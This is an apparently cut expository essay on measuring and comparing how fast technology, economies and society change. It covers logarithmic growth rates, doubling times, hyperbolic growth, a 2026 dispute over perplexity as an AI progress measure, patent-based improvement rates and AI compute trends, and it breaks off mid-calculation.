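# Comparing how fast technology, economies and societies change

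## Growth rates, doubling times and the shapes of growth

Technology, the economy and society change at very different speeds. The computing power used to train the largest AI models grows several-fold in a year, while a rich country's output grows by two or three per cent. Laws and moral attitudes may take decades to shift. We need a way to compare these speeds before we can judge whether institutions can keep up with machines, or whether one great turning point could arrive for all three at once.

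A well-known source for the idea that technology and society change together is *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, who had helped to develop the electronic computer. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and "the mode of human life" were changing ever faster and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and it treats technical progress and changes in how people live as one movement towards a single point. Von Neumann was more guarded in his own writing. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a magazine essay of 1955, he held that even modest technological changes "profoundly transform political and social relationships", but added that most first guesses about those transformations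 are wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI capabilities that improve from month to month with major legislation that takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, so the technology can change while lawmakers are still working on a law. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the cost of adjusting to a new technology may be higher the faster it arrives, and that regulators, courts and democratic procedures might lag behind.

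Comparing the three domains requires a quantity to measure in each. For technology, common choices are the price of a computation and the number of transistors on a chip. For the economy, they are gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) and output per person. Society, in the broad sense of attitudes, laws, institutions and culture, is harder to measure. Researchers use quantities such as the share of people who hold a given view or the share of countries with a given law. The choice matters because a domain has no speed apart from the measure used. For example, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research group updated in November 2026, gives different growth rates for two measures of technology. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown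 by 49% a year since 2023.

### Growth rate and doubling time

An extra trillion dollars of output and an extra billion transistors have no common unit, but proportional changes can go side by side. If a measure moves from x₁ at time t₁ to x₂ at time t₂, its logarithmic growth rate (growth rate, for short) is

g = ln(x₂ / x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The units of the measure cancel in the ratio, which leaves a plain number per year. The doubling time is the time that a steady g needs to turn x into 2x. Since ln 2 is 0.693,

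doubling time = 0.693 / g

A measure that grows by 2% in a year has a growth rate of ln 1.02, or 0.0198. Dividing 0.693 by 0.0198 gives a doubling time of 35 years. The same two steps convert the other rates in the table.

| Change in one year | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0198 | 35 years |
| 42% | 0.351 | about 2 years |
| 4.5-fold | 1.504 | about 5.5 months |

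Growth of 2% a year is ordinary for a rich economy. The 42% corresponds to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The 4.5-fold figure fits the estimate in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) that the training compute of frontier AI models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024.

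Percentages can mislead when growth rates are far apart. A 4.5-fold rise in a year is an increase of 350%, which looks 175 times as fast as 2% a year. As monthly rates, the two become 13.4% and 0.165%, a ratio of about 81. The ratio changes only because the compounding period is shorter. The ratio of the logarithmic rates is 76 whatever the period. For the same reason, the banker's shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage rate to find the doubling time works well at 2% but badly at 350%, where it gives two and a half months instead of five and a half.

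### Linear, exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

The doubling-time formula assumes that g stays constant. Often it does not, and the way it moves gives growth its shape.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period:

x = a + bt

A quantity x that grows linearly, by b per unit of time, has a growth rate of b/x. This rate falls as x rises, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Output can grow linearly even when the effort behind it rises rapidly. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, cites Rescher's law, which proposes that the total number of first-rate scientific findings rises only with the logarithm of the investment in science. Under this law, investment has to grow exponentially to keep discoveries coming at a steady pace.

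Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period:

x = x₀e^(gt)

where x₀ is the starting value. Here g is constant, and one doubling time describes the whole curve. People often say "exponential" when they mean "very fast", but the word carries no such information. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fits an exponential curve to world population between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, and the fit implies a doubling time of about 1,900 years. At the other extreme, von Neumann estimated in a piece on atomic defence that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which over ten years comes to a thousandfold increase.

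Logistic growth begins like exponential growth and then levels off below a ceiling, K:

x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

The date m is when x reaches half the ceiling K, and r is the initial growth rate. Later, the growth rate g is r(1 − x/K). When x reaches a tenth of the ceiling, g is still nine tenths of r, so an exponential fits early data almost as well, and the ceiling is hard to estimate from them. After m, x cannot double again. Shares of a population are a natural candidate for this shape because they cannot exceed 100%. Sandberg also applies it to knowledge, arguing that if the number of useful facts is finite, discovery must slow as the remaining ones become harder to find.

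Hyperbolic growth has the equation

x = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T is the pole, the date at which the curve goes to infinity. At time t, the distance to the pole is T − t. For x to double, that distance has to halve, and it does so after (T − t)/2. Each doubling therefore takes half the time left before T. The next takes half of what then remains, and infinitely many doublings fit in before the pole. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog essay on the history of growth, has a simplified population that behaves this way, with a pole at about the year 2000.

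| Year | Population | Years left (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 2,000 |
| 1000 | 200 million | 1,000 |
| 1500 | 400 million | 500 |
| 1750 | 800 million | 250 |
| 1875 | 1,600 million | 125 |

Population multiplied by years left comes to 200 billion in every row, and that product is C.

A single doubling time cannot describe such a curve. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) says that nobody should use doubling times for anything except exponential growth, and that applying the exponential formula elsewhere is even worse. A hyperbola with its pole at time T has a growth rate of 1/(T − t), which is 0.01 a year when the pole is a century away. The exponential formula then gives a doubling time of 69 years, but the true figure is 50. A ban still seems too strict, because a doubling time for a stated period is a useful summary of that period,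 as long as nobody projects it forward without checking that the growth rate has held steady.

The curves differ because of feedback. Growth is linear when the amount added per year does not depend on x, exponential when it is proportional to x, and hyperbolic when it is proportional to x². Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that any power of x above 1 makes x reach infinity in a finite time. The usual explanation for population is that more people make more inventions, inventions raise the food supply, and more food supports more people.

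No real population becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette interpret a pole as a sign of an approaching change of regime, and world population has left its hyperbolic path. By their dates, it doubled from 2 billion to 4 billion in the 47 years from 1927 to 1974. On a hyperbolic path, the next doubling would have taken about half as long. It took about 49 years, since Yakovenko's data put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023.

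Two graphs help tell the shapes apart. If the logarithm of x plotted against time is a straight line, growth is exponential, and if the line bends upwards, growth is faster than exponential. Yakovenko recommends plotting 1/x as well, because a hyperbola then becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the pole. An upward bend on the first graph does not by itself imply a pole. For example, Sandberg describes a model by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in which x grows as e^(ct²), with c a constant. Its growth rate, 2ct, rises for ever but is finite at every date. Real data may not show whether a curve has a pole. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* found that storage, bandwidth and calculation speed all improved faster than exponentially over long spans, but could not tell curves with a pole from curves without one.

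### What "fast" can mean

Much confusion about the pace of change comes from using "fast" to mean a high growth rate, a rising growth rate, or a short duration. A process can have one of these without the others.

Additions to the world's stock of AI computing power are growing quickly, but their growth rate is not rising. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Few things in an economy grow so quickly. In 2023, however, it grew at roughly sixfold a year, so the growth rate has fallen by about half.

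A better example of acceleration is the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR tracks, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI models can complete at a given success rate. O'Neill and colleagues fit a doubling time of about seven months to 2019 to 2025, or growth of a little over threefold a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. An earlier version of the test gave 109 days for the same period, but the difference reflects a new set of tasks and is not evidence of acceleration. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes a move from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. In logarithmic terms, going from threefold to tenfold roughly doubles the growth rate, from 1.1 to 2.3.

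Whether a trend has accelerated is a statistical question. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four capability measures and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A trend can also speed up once and then continue at a steady rate. For example, Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

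How long a process takes is different from how fast it is changing. A chip that performs an operation in a billionth of a second is quick even if chips never improve, and a parliament may need years to pass a bill even when the rest of politics is in upheaval. Sandberg notes that a transition could be fast or slow on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human beings or history, and the word means something different in each case. Durations also vary within a domain. In computing, Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build.

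Von Neumann argued in his 1955 essay that most time scales in human affairs are hard to change because they depend on "human reaction times, habits, and other physiological and psychological factors". He thought faster machinery had therefore done little to shorten political and economic processes, and had mostly enlarged the area they covered in the same time. War was the exception that worried him, because a minor invention might now prove decisive before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

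Compounding a growth rate over a duration shows how far a measure moves while a decision is pending. If a bill takes three years to go from first draft to final vote, a measure that grows by 2% a year rises by 6% in that time. One that grows by 42% a year nearly triples, and one that grows 4.5-fold a year increases about 91-fold.

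## Putting unlike changes on one scale

Training compute can rise 91-fold while a parliament works on one bill, but nobody would call the resulting models 91 times as able. How much better they are depends on whether we measure the length of the tasks they finish, their test scores or how well they predict text. Growth rates can be compared across these measures because their only unit is time, but each measure of the same change has its own growth rate.

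In the simplest case, one measure is a power of another. If y = x^k, then ln y = k ln x, so y's growth rate is k times x's. The exponent k is an elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines as the percentage change in an output that a 1% change in one input causes while the other inputs stay the same. For example, if a town's radius grows by 1% a year, its area grows by 2% a year, and neither figure is the town's true speed. Anyone who reports that one domain moves ten times as fast as another has therefore chosen a particular power of each measure, perhaps without noticing.

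The choice of measure can matter as much as the difference between domains. The growth rate of training compute was 76 times that of an economy growing 2% a year, and the gap between two measures within AI is about as large. Frontier training compute, which grows fivefold a year, has a growth rate of 1.61. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, that it fell at a rate of only 0.022 a year in OpenAI's models until early 2026. The ratio of the two rates is 73, though the comparison is rough because the compute figure covers the whole frontier and the perplexity figure covers one company.

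With other functions, even the shape of growth changes. Sandberg describes a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which computer speed, V, is the exponential of the world's stock of knowledge, X:

V = e^X

If a constant number of people work without help from computers, knowledge grows linearly (X = t) and computer speed grows exponentially (V = e^t). The growth rate of knowledge is 1/t, so it falls from 10% per unit of time at t = 10 to 1% at t = 100. The growth rate of computer speed stays constant. Progress therefore slows when measured by knowledge but follows Moore's law when measured by computer speed, and both descriptions are consistent with the model.

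### Ways of making changes comparable

Logarithmic growth rates are the usual starting point, and they work well for quantities with a true zero, such as dollars, people or transistors. They also stay the same if every value is too high by the same factor, because the factor cancels. METR's task lengths, for example, rest on uncertain estimates of how long people need for each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked those estimates and found that a systematic error could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

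An arbitrary zero is a bigger problem because it makes percentage growth rates meaningless. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks and sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, a rise of 15%. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same improvement would be a rise of 67%. Only differences in points are meaningful on such a scale.

Shares and test scores have a ceiling as well as a floor. Suppose support for some view rises from 90% to 95%. The share of supporters has grown by about 5%, while the share of opponents has halved, and these are the same event. Log-odds remove the mismatch. For a share p, they are

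L = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the speed of change is (L₂ − L₁) / (t₂ − t₁). In the example, the log-odds of support rise by 0.75 and the log-odds of opposition fall by 0.75. A logistic curve with its ceiling at 100% becomes a straight line with slope r, which makes it easy to see whether a change in opinion is keeping its pace.

Near 0% and 100%, a small survey error looks like a large movement in log-odds. Going from 99% to 99.5% is almost as large a change on this scale as going from 90% to 95%. Log-odds should also be calculated relative to the highest achievable score, which may be below 100%. If 2% of a test's answer keys are wrong, scores will stall near 98% and progress will seem to stop. Equal log-odds gains on different tests also don't mean equal gains in ability. If all the questions on a test are about equally hard, a slight gain in ability can take a model from getting almost none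 right to getting almost all right.

Another approach is to ask what a change is worth to the people who use it. If a technology supplies a service with a price, the cost in working time is

hours of work = price of the service / hourly wage

The economist William Nordhaus did this for light in the 1990s, in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* The unit was 1,000 lumen-hours, about what an old 100-watt bulb gives off in forty minutes. Nordhaus estimated that buying this much light took a worker some 41 hours of labour in ancient Babylonia, more than 5 hours in 1800, and less than half a second in 1992. Between 1800 and 1992, the amount of light an hour's work could buy grew about 45,000-fold, a growth rate of 0.056 a year.

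Conventional price indexes missed most of this because they tracked the prices of candles, gas and electricity and made little adjustment for the extra light that each new source produced. Over those two centuries, they overstated the rise in the price of light roughly a thousandfold, or by 3.6% a year, which is faster than a rich economy usually grows.

Measuring change by its value to users also has limits. A household that can already read at night gains little from another thousandfold fall in the price of light, so falling prices are a poor guide to welfare. Measuring the price of light in hours of work also mixes improvements in lamps with rising wages. Many social changes, such as changes to marriage law, have no price.

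We can avoid units altogether by turning a change into time:

years of progress = change in the measure / earlier change per year

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post, applies this to gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models on a benchmark index of Anthropic's. The index was rising by 29 points a year, so the gaps come to about three weeks of progress. The result is easy to grasp and works for attitudes as well as chips. But it depends heavily on the baseline. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o3 is 18 points ahead of GPT-4o, which is 1.3 years of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year and three years at the pace of 6 points for models without reasoning training. If the baseline pace is close to zero, almost any change looks like decades.

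One can also measure change per tick of a domain's own clock, such as a human generation or a product cycle. This is gτ, where g is the growth rate and τ is the length of a tick. Transistor counts that grow by 42% a year have about 18 times the growth rate of an economy that grows by 2%. But their changes per tick are almost equal, at 0.70 in logarithmic terms for transistors over a two-year product cycle and 0.59 for the economy over a thirty-year generation. Evolutionary biologists face the same choice between the darwin, which measures change per million years, and the haldane, which measures change per generation.

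The weakness of measuring change per release or per generation is that someone has to choose the unit, and its length can change. After GPT-4 in March 2023, the next OpenAI model to beat it on Epoch AI's index came 13 months later and scored 1.4 points higher. GPT-5.3 Codex came eight weeks after GPT-5.2 Pro and scored 1.2 points higher. The uncertainty in each score is larger than these gains, but taken at face value, progress per release barely changed while progress per year rose more than fivefold. Change per release or generation is useful for judging how much a product team or a generation of voters must absorb at once, but change per year matters more to a regulator whose procedure takes three years.

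### What survives a change of measure

If we replace a measure x with y = f(x), where f is any increasing function, y crosses the threshold f(c) on the same date that x crosses c. In Sandberg's "linear takeover", for example, machine intelligence grows linearly, as a + bt, and passes a constant human level. If we perceive intelligence as the exponential of its true value, machines seem to stay near the bottom for a long time and then rise rapidly. People watching the two curves would get very different warnings, but the crossing date is the same.

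The date of a pole survives too, as long as f has no upper bound. In a later version of Moravec's model, computers do the research, so knowledge grows at a pace equal to computer speed. The solution, with the pole at t = 0 and t negative before it, is

X = ln(−1/t) and V = −1/t

| Time left before the pole | Knowledge, X | Computer speed, V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 |
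| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 |

Both go to infinity at the same moment, though knowledge is still only 4.6 when a hundredth of a unit of time remains. A bounded measure removes the pole. If x = 1/(T − t) and we record x/(1 + x) instead, as a test with a maximum score might, the curve reaches 1 on the date T with a finite slope.

Growth rates depend on the scale we choose, as the town and Moravec's model show, and so does acceleration. By stretching the vertical axis in the right places, we can turn any smoothly rising curve into a straight line, an accelerating curve or a slowing one. Anyone who claims that progress is speeding up therefore needs a reason to prefer the scale on which it does. One good reason would be that equal steps on the scale have equal effects on something we care about, such as output per hour.

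Measures taken at different points in a chain of causes can also diverge. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, a growth rate in efficiency of 0.94 a year. This efficiency could accelerate without capabilities accelerating if each further gain in efficiency adds less capability than the one before. Different tests can also give different results for the same period. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures. The exception came from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on work of that kind.

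A sudden break in a trend is more robust to rescaling than a gradual bend. If the slope of x jumps at some date, the slope of any smooth, strictly rising function of x jumps at the same date. The ratio of the slope just after the jump to the slope just before it also stays the same, because rescaling multiplies both slopes by the same amount. This assumes that one measure is a function of the other. If two models have equal values of x but different values of y, no rescaling can turn one record into the other.

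### The 2026 dispute over perplexity

That assumption matters for an argument between AI developers in late 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, publishes the company's record of pretraining loss and proposes perplexity as a shared measure that developers could use in safety standards. Labs would agree on common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

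*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these values is the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is its exponential. Lower values of either mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2.

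Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Because log-perplexity is a logarithm, these slopes are proportional rates of decline in perplexity. Perplexity would halve in about 32 years at the earlier rate and in about four and a half years at the later one.

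Percentage changes in the loss itself are less reliable, because some text is unpredictable and nobody knows exactly how much of the loss is therefore unavoidable. Suppose log-perplexity falls from 0.50 to 0.344 in a year, a drop of 31%. If 0.20 of it was unavoidable, the avoidable part fell from 0.30 to 0.144, a drop of 52%.

The sevenfold figure is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the record may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so cutting the same text into fewer, longer tokens raises the loss even if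 the model predicts the text equally well. The post also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Its author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's sample of code is small.

Another objection is that the break is real but has been misinterpreted. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the 2026 models then benefited from two years of research and spare computing power at once. If so, the break reflects a catch-up after a stall, and the slope since February is a poor guide to the next few years. This explanation is hard to dismiss because the line was flat before the break.

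Benchmark results are evidence against a sevenfold acceleration in capabilities. According to Techkoll, METR sees no break in early 2026 in Epoch AI's index or in its own capability index, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR did find that progress on Anthropic's index accelerated, but by 1.9-fold and from October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The mismatch was reversed in earlier years, when OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while Epoch AI's index rose by 27 points.

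Loss and benchmark scores measure different things. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Epoch AI's table has 128.8 and 147.1). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to Techkoll, METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss.

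*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the 4 December reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, centres on reinforcement learning. Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but as the basis for a limit it misses much of what makes models capable. According to Lorica's account of the post, a limit on pretraining would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve. METR's reading is that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels are not comparable.

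Kaplan's first objection seems decisive against loss as a sole yardstick, given the example of o3. It is weaker against loss as one measure among several, since pretraining is still the foundation for the later stages, and loss does not run into a maximum score as benchmarks do. How fast AI progresses in a year depends on which of them we read:

| Measure | Earlier pace, per year | Later pace, per year | Speed-up |
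|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity, OpenAI | 0.022 lower (2022 to early 2026) | 0.156 lower (since February 2026) | 7.1 |
| Task length, METR | 3.3-fold (original estimate) | about 10-fold (recent models) | about 2, in growth rates |
| Benchmark index, Epoch AI | 6 points (non-reasoning models) | 14 points (reasoning models, since September 2024) | 2.3 |

The tenfold figure for task length is from *METR Time Horizons* and assumes a doubling every three and a half months. METR's 89-day doubling time would make it seventeenfold. Task length has the most intuitive unit of the three, but equal multiples are not equally hard. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5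 hours, though both are tenfold. A burst of growth in task length could mean only that models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

AI performance in a company's daily work may follow yet another curve. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths inferred from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google, at a success rate of 80%. The inferred lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam also finds that these ratios are growing. If that is right, the benchmarks overstate the speed of progress as well as its level, whereas a constant ratio would leave the growth rate unchanged.

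## How fast technologies improve

Most AI benchmarks cover only a few years, but engineers have kept records of many other technologies for decades. These records give a better idea of how fast technology as a whole improves. Old and new products can be hard to compare, though, because they may have almost nothing in common physically. For example, punched cards and memory chips both store data, but they can't be compared by counting transistors because punched cards have none.

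### Measuring what a technology does

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee got round this in two papers of 2006 and 2008. They measured how well a technology performs its function, such as storing information or energy, for the resources it takes:

functional measure = amount of the function performed / cost, weight, volume or time used

*A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) gives examples from both papers: megabits of data stored per cubic centimetre, millions of computer instructions per second per cubic centimetre, and watt-hours of energy stored per kilogram. Such measures still work when one kind of device replaces another, and they don't depend on how many devices are built. Building twice as many batteries doubles the energy they can store, but the watt-hours per kilogram stay the same.

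Magee, an engineer at MIT, began collecting improvement rates in 2003, one technology at a time, and told MIT News that many things "weren't going as fast as Moore's Law". Researchers usually plot the best value achieved so far against time and fit an exponential to the resulting performance curve. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) review such studies going back to 1965 and conclude that each technology's growth rate is roughly constant over the long term, but that rates differ widely between technologies.

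Other researchers have described technologies with S-curves such as the logistic, which level off. Singh and colleagues accept that short stretches of data can look like this, but argue that the levelling off disappears over longer periods when the record covers the whole technology rather than a single firm or component. The record behaves like a random walk around the exponential, so later years do not make up for a bad one, and longer forecasts are less certain.

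The improvement may come from accumulated production rather than the passage of time. Under Wright's law, which dates from 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20 and cumulative production doubles every two years, cost falls by 10.6% a year. A cost that depended only on the date could follow the same curve, so the curve alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Singh and colleagues cite a study of military production in the Second World War, in which growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If that holds elsewhere, some of the steady progress in these records depends on how much people buy.

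### Predicted rates for 1,757 technologies

Magee's group had reliable measurements for about 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of US patents. Singh and colleagues used patents to predict improvement rates for nearly all the others.

Singh and colleagues began with 5.08 million US patents granted between January 1976 and June 2015. Examiners file each patent under two systems of classes, one American and one international. The researchers paired every American class with every international class, which made about 284,000 pairs, and looked for patents that belonged to both classes in a pair. For example, the American class for internal-combustion engines and the international class for combustion engines share 20,575 patents. The researchers call a large overlap like this a "technology domain", meaning a set of inventions that perform the same function using the same body of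 knowledge.

They discarded overlaps smaller than chance would produce. For instance, image projectors and electrical switchboards share two patents, when random filing would give about nine. If a patent belonged to several overlaps, they assigned it to the largest. Finally, they ignored overlaps with fewer than 100 patents, which left 1,757 technology domains containing 97% of the patents.

The next step uses citations. Patents cite earlier patents, and the citations form paths from old inventions to new ones. A patent is central if many of these paths run through it. Age and field also affect how patents cite each other, so the researchers compared each patent's centrality with its value in randomly rewired versions of the network. This gave a score between 0 and 1, which they took three years after the patent's grant. The average score in a technology domain, X, then predicts its yearly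 improvement rate, K:

K = e^(6.217X − 4.974) × e^(σ²/2)

The second factor is a statistical correction for converting logarithms back into ordinary rates. Without it, an average score of 0.5 gives a predicted improvement rate of 15.5% a year, and each 0.11 increase in the score doubles that rate. Technologies with central patents tend to improve faster, perhaps because they draw more on advances elsewhere.

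The coefficients come from the 30 technologies with measured rates. For these technologies, average centrality has a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rate. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) had tested centrality against other patent statistics using cross-validation, which fits a formula to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Centrality was the most reliable predictor and accounted for 64% of the variance in improvement rates. That is a good result for a single predictor, but estimates for individual technologies can still be far off.

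The rates for the 1,757 technology domains are therefore predictions, not direct measurements. The published version of the study, *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021), has "predictions" in its title where the 2020 preprint had "estimates". According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the published rates range from 2% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216% a year, for systems that exchange information between several channels. The highest rate in the preprint was 228.8%, for network management.

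Most technologies are near the bottom of this range. In the preprint, 83% of technology domains improve by less than 25% a year and more than 60% by less than 12.5%. A few very fast technologies raise the average to 19%, above the typical rate. All 20 of the fastest domains involve software, while the 20 slowest include candles, handles, clothes hangers and hammocks. The number of patents in a domain makes little difference to how fast it improves. Among the 50 domains with the most patents, the fastest has the fifth most and the slowest has the sixth most.

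Integrated chips, the subject of Moore's law, improve by 42% a year in the published version and 36.5% in the preprint. Of the 1,757 technology domains, 201 improve faster than 36.5% a year, and just over half of those are in computing and communications. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016) belongs to a line of research that attributes such differences to how products are designed. If many parts of a product interact, improving one part is more likely to cause problems in another.

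The highest rates are also the least certain. Researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods, so the formula's highest predictions have had little testing. Singh and colleagues note that their rates for software systems are higher than the measured rates for many algorithms. The units are also ambiguous, because they define the growth rate as logarithmic but describe their results as percentage changes per year. The two readings barely differ for slowly improving technologies, but a rate of 228.8% could mean either a 3.3-fold or an almost tenfold improvement every year.

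### Smil's case that electronics is an exception

Moore's law has changed over time. In 1965, Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, at least in the short term. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil, in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, puts the later pace at a doubling every 18 months, or 46% a year. The 46% is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to an increase of 59% from one year to the next.

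Smil complains that this record has raised expectations for everything else. He argues that the doubling time of transistor density is "no guide to technical progress generally", because modern life depends on food, energy and transport, which improve far more slowly. American corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950. The efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose by about 1.5% a year during the twentieth century, and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. Most of Smil's figures are between 1.5% and 3% a year, at least an order of magnitude below Moore's law.

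The patent results offer a rough test, although the two sources rarely measure the same thing:

| Technology | Smil's measured rate, per year | Patent prediction for a related technology domain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 46% (transistor density) | 42.6% (semiconductor devices) |
| Lighting | 2.6% (indoor light per watt) | 16.6% (lighting systems and fixtures) |
| Cars | 2.5% (distance per gallon) | 14.0% (internal-combustion engines) |

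The preprint's estimates support Smil's ranking. Batteries and fuel cells (13.3% a year), electric motors (8.8%) and oil and gas drilling (6.5%) also improve far more slowly than semiconductors. But the gaps are much smaller than Smil's. Semiconductors improve about three times as fast as combustion engines and six or seven times as fast as drilling, and only 134 of the 1,757 technology domains improve by less than 5% a year.

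Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. A turbogenerator cannot turn more than 100% of its heat into electricity, so its efficiency has to level off, but its power per kilogram or per dollar need not. Smil's corn figure is a national average, which depends on farmers' soil and habits as well as on the best available seed, whereas performance curves track record results.

Even so, the patent predictions for slow technologies look too high. At 14% a year, combustion engines would become about 190 times as good in forty years. According to Smil, the fuel efficiency of new American cars rose from 13.5 to 37 miles per gallon between 1973 and 2014, less than threefold, and it is hard to think of a measure on which ordinary engines improved 190-fold. Changes in patenting practices may also cause errors. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), which compared patent-based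 predictions with yields from field tests, ran its calculations separately on patents up to 2005 and up to 2013 because these practices had changed in between.

Smil's examples also count against the idea that every technology improves at a constant rate. Intercontinental travel sped up from 35 km/h by ocean liner in 1900 to 885 km/h by Boeing 707 in 1958, or 5.6% a year, and has hardly become faster since. Speed may be the wrong measure for testing that idea, and passenger-kilometres per dollar may have kept improving, but travellers still cannot cross the Atlantic in two hours.

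Evidence from both sources supports Smil's claim that how fast chips improve is a poor guide to progress in farming, energy and transport. But exceptionally fast improvement extends beyond electronics to much of software and telecommunications. Smil also acknowledges that advances in chips have improved lighting and solar cells.

### Spending and efficiency in AI

The growth of AI training compute is hard to compare with these figures because training compute is not a functional measure. A developer can double the compute of a training run by buying twice as many chips, even if no technology has improved.

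Epoch AI's figures make it possible to separate bigger budgets from better chips. The fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute has a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar since 2023 gives

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

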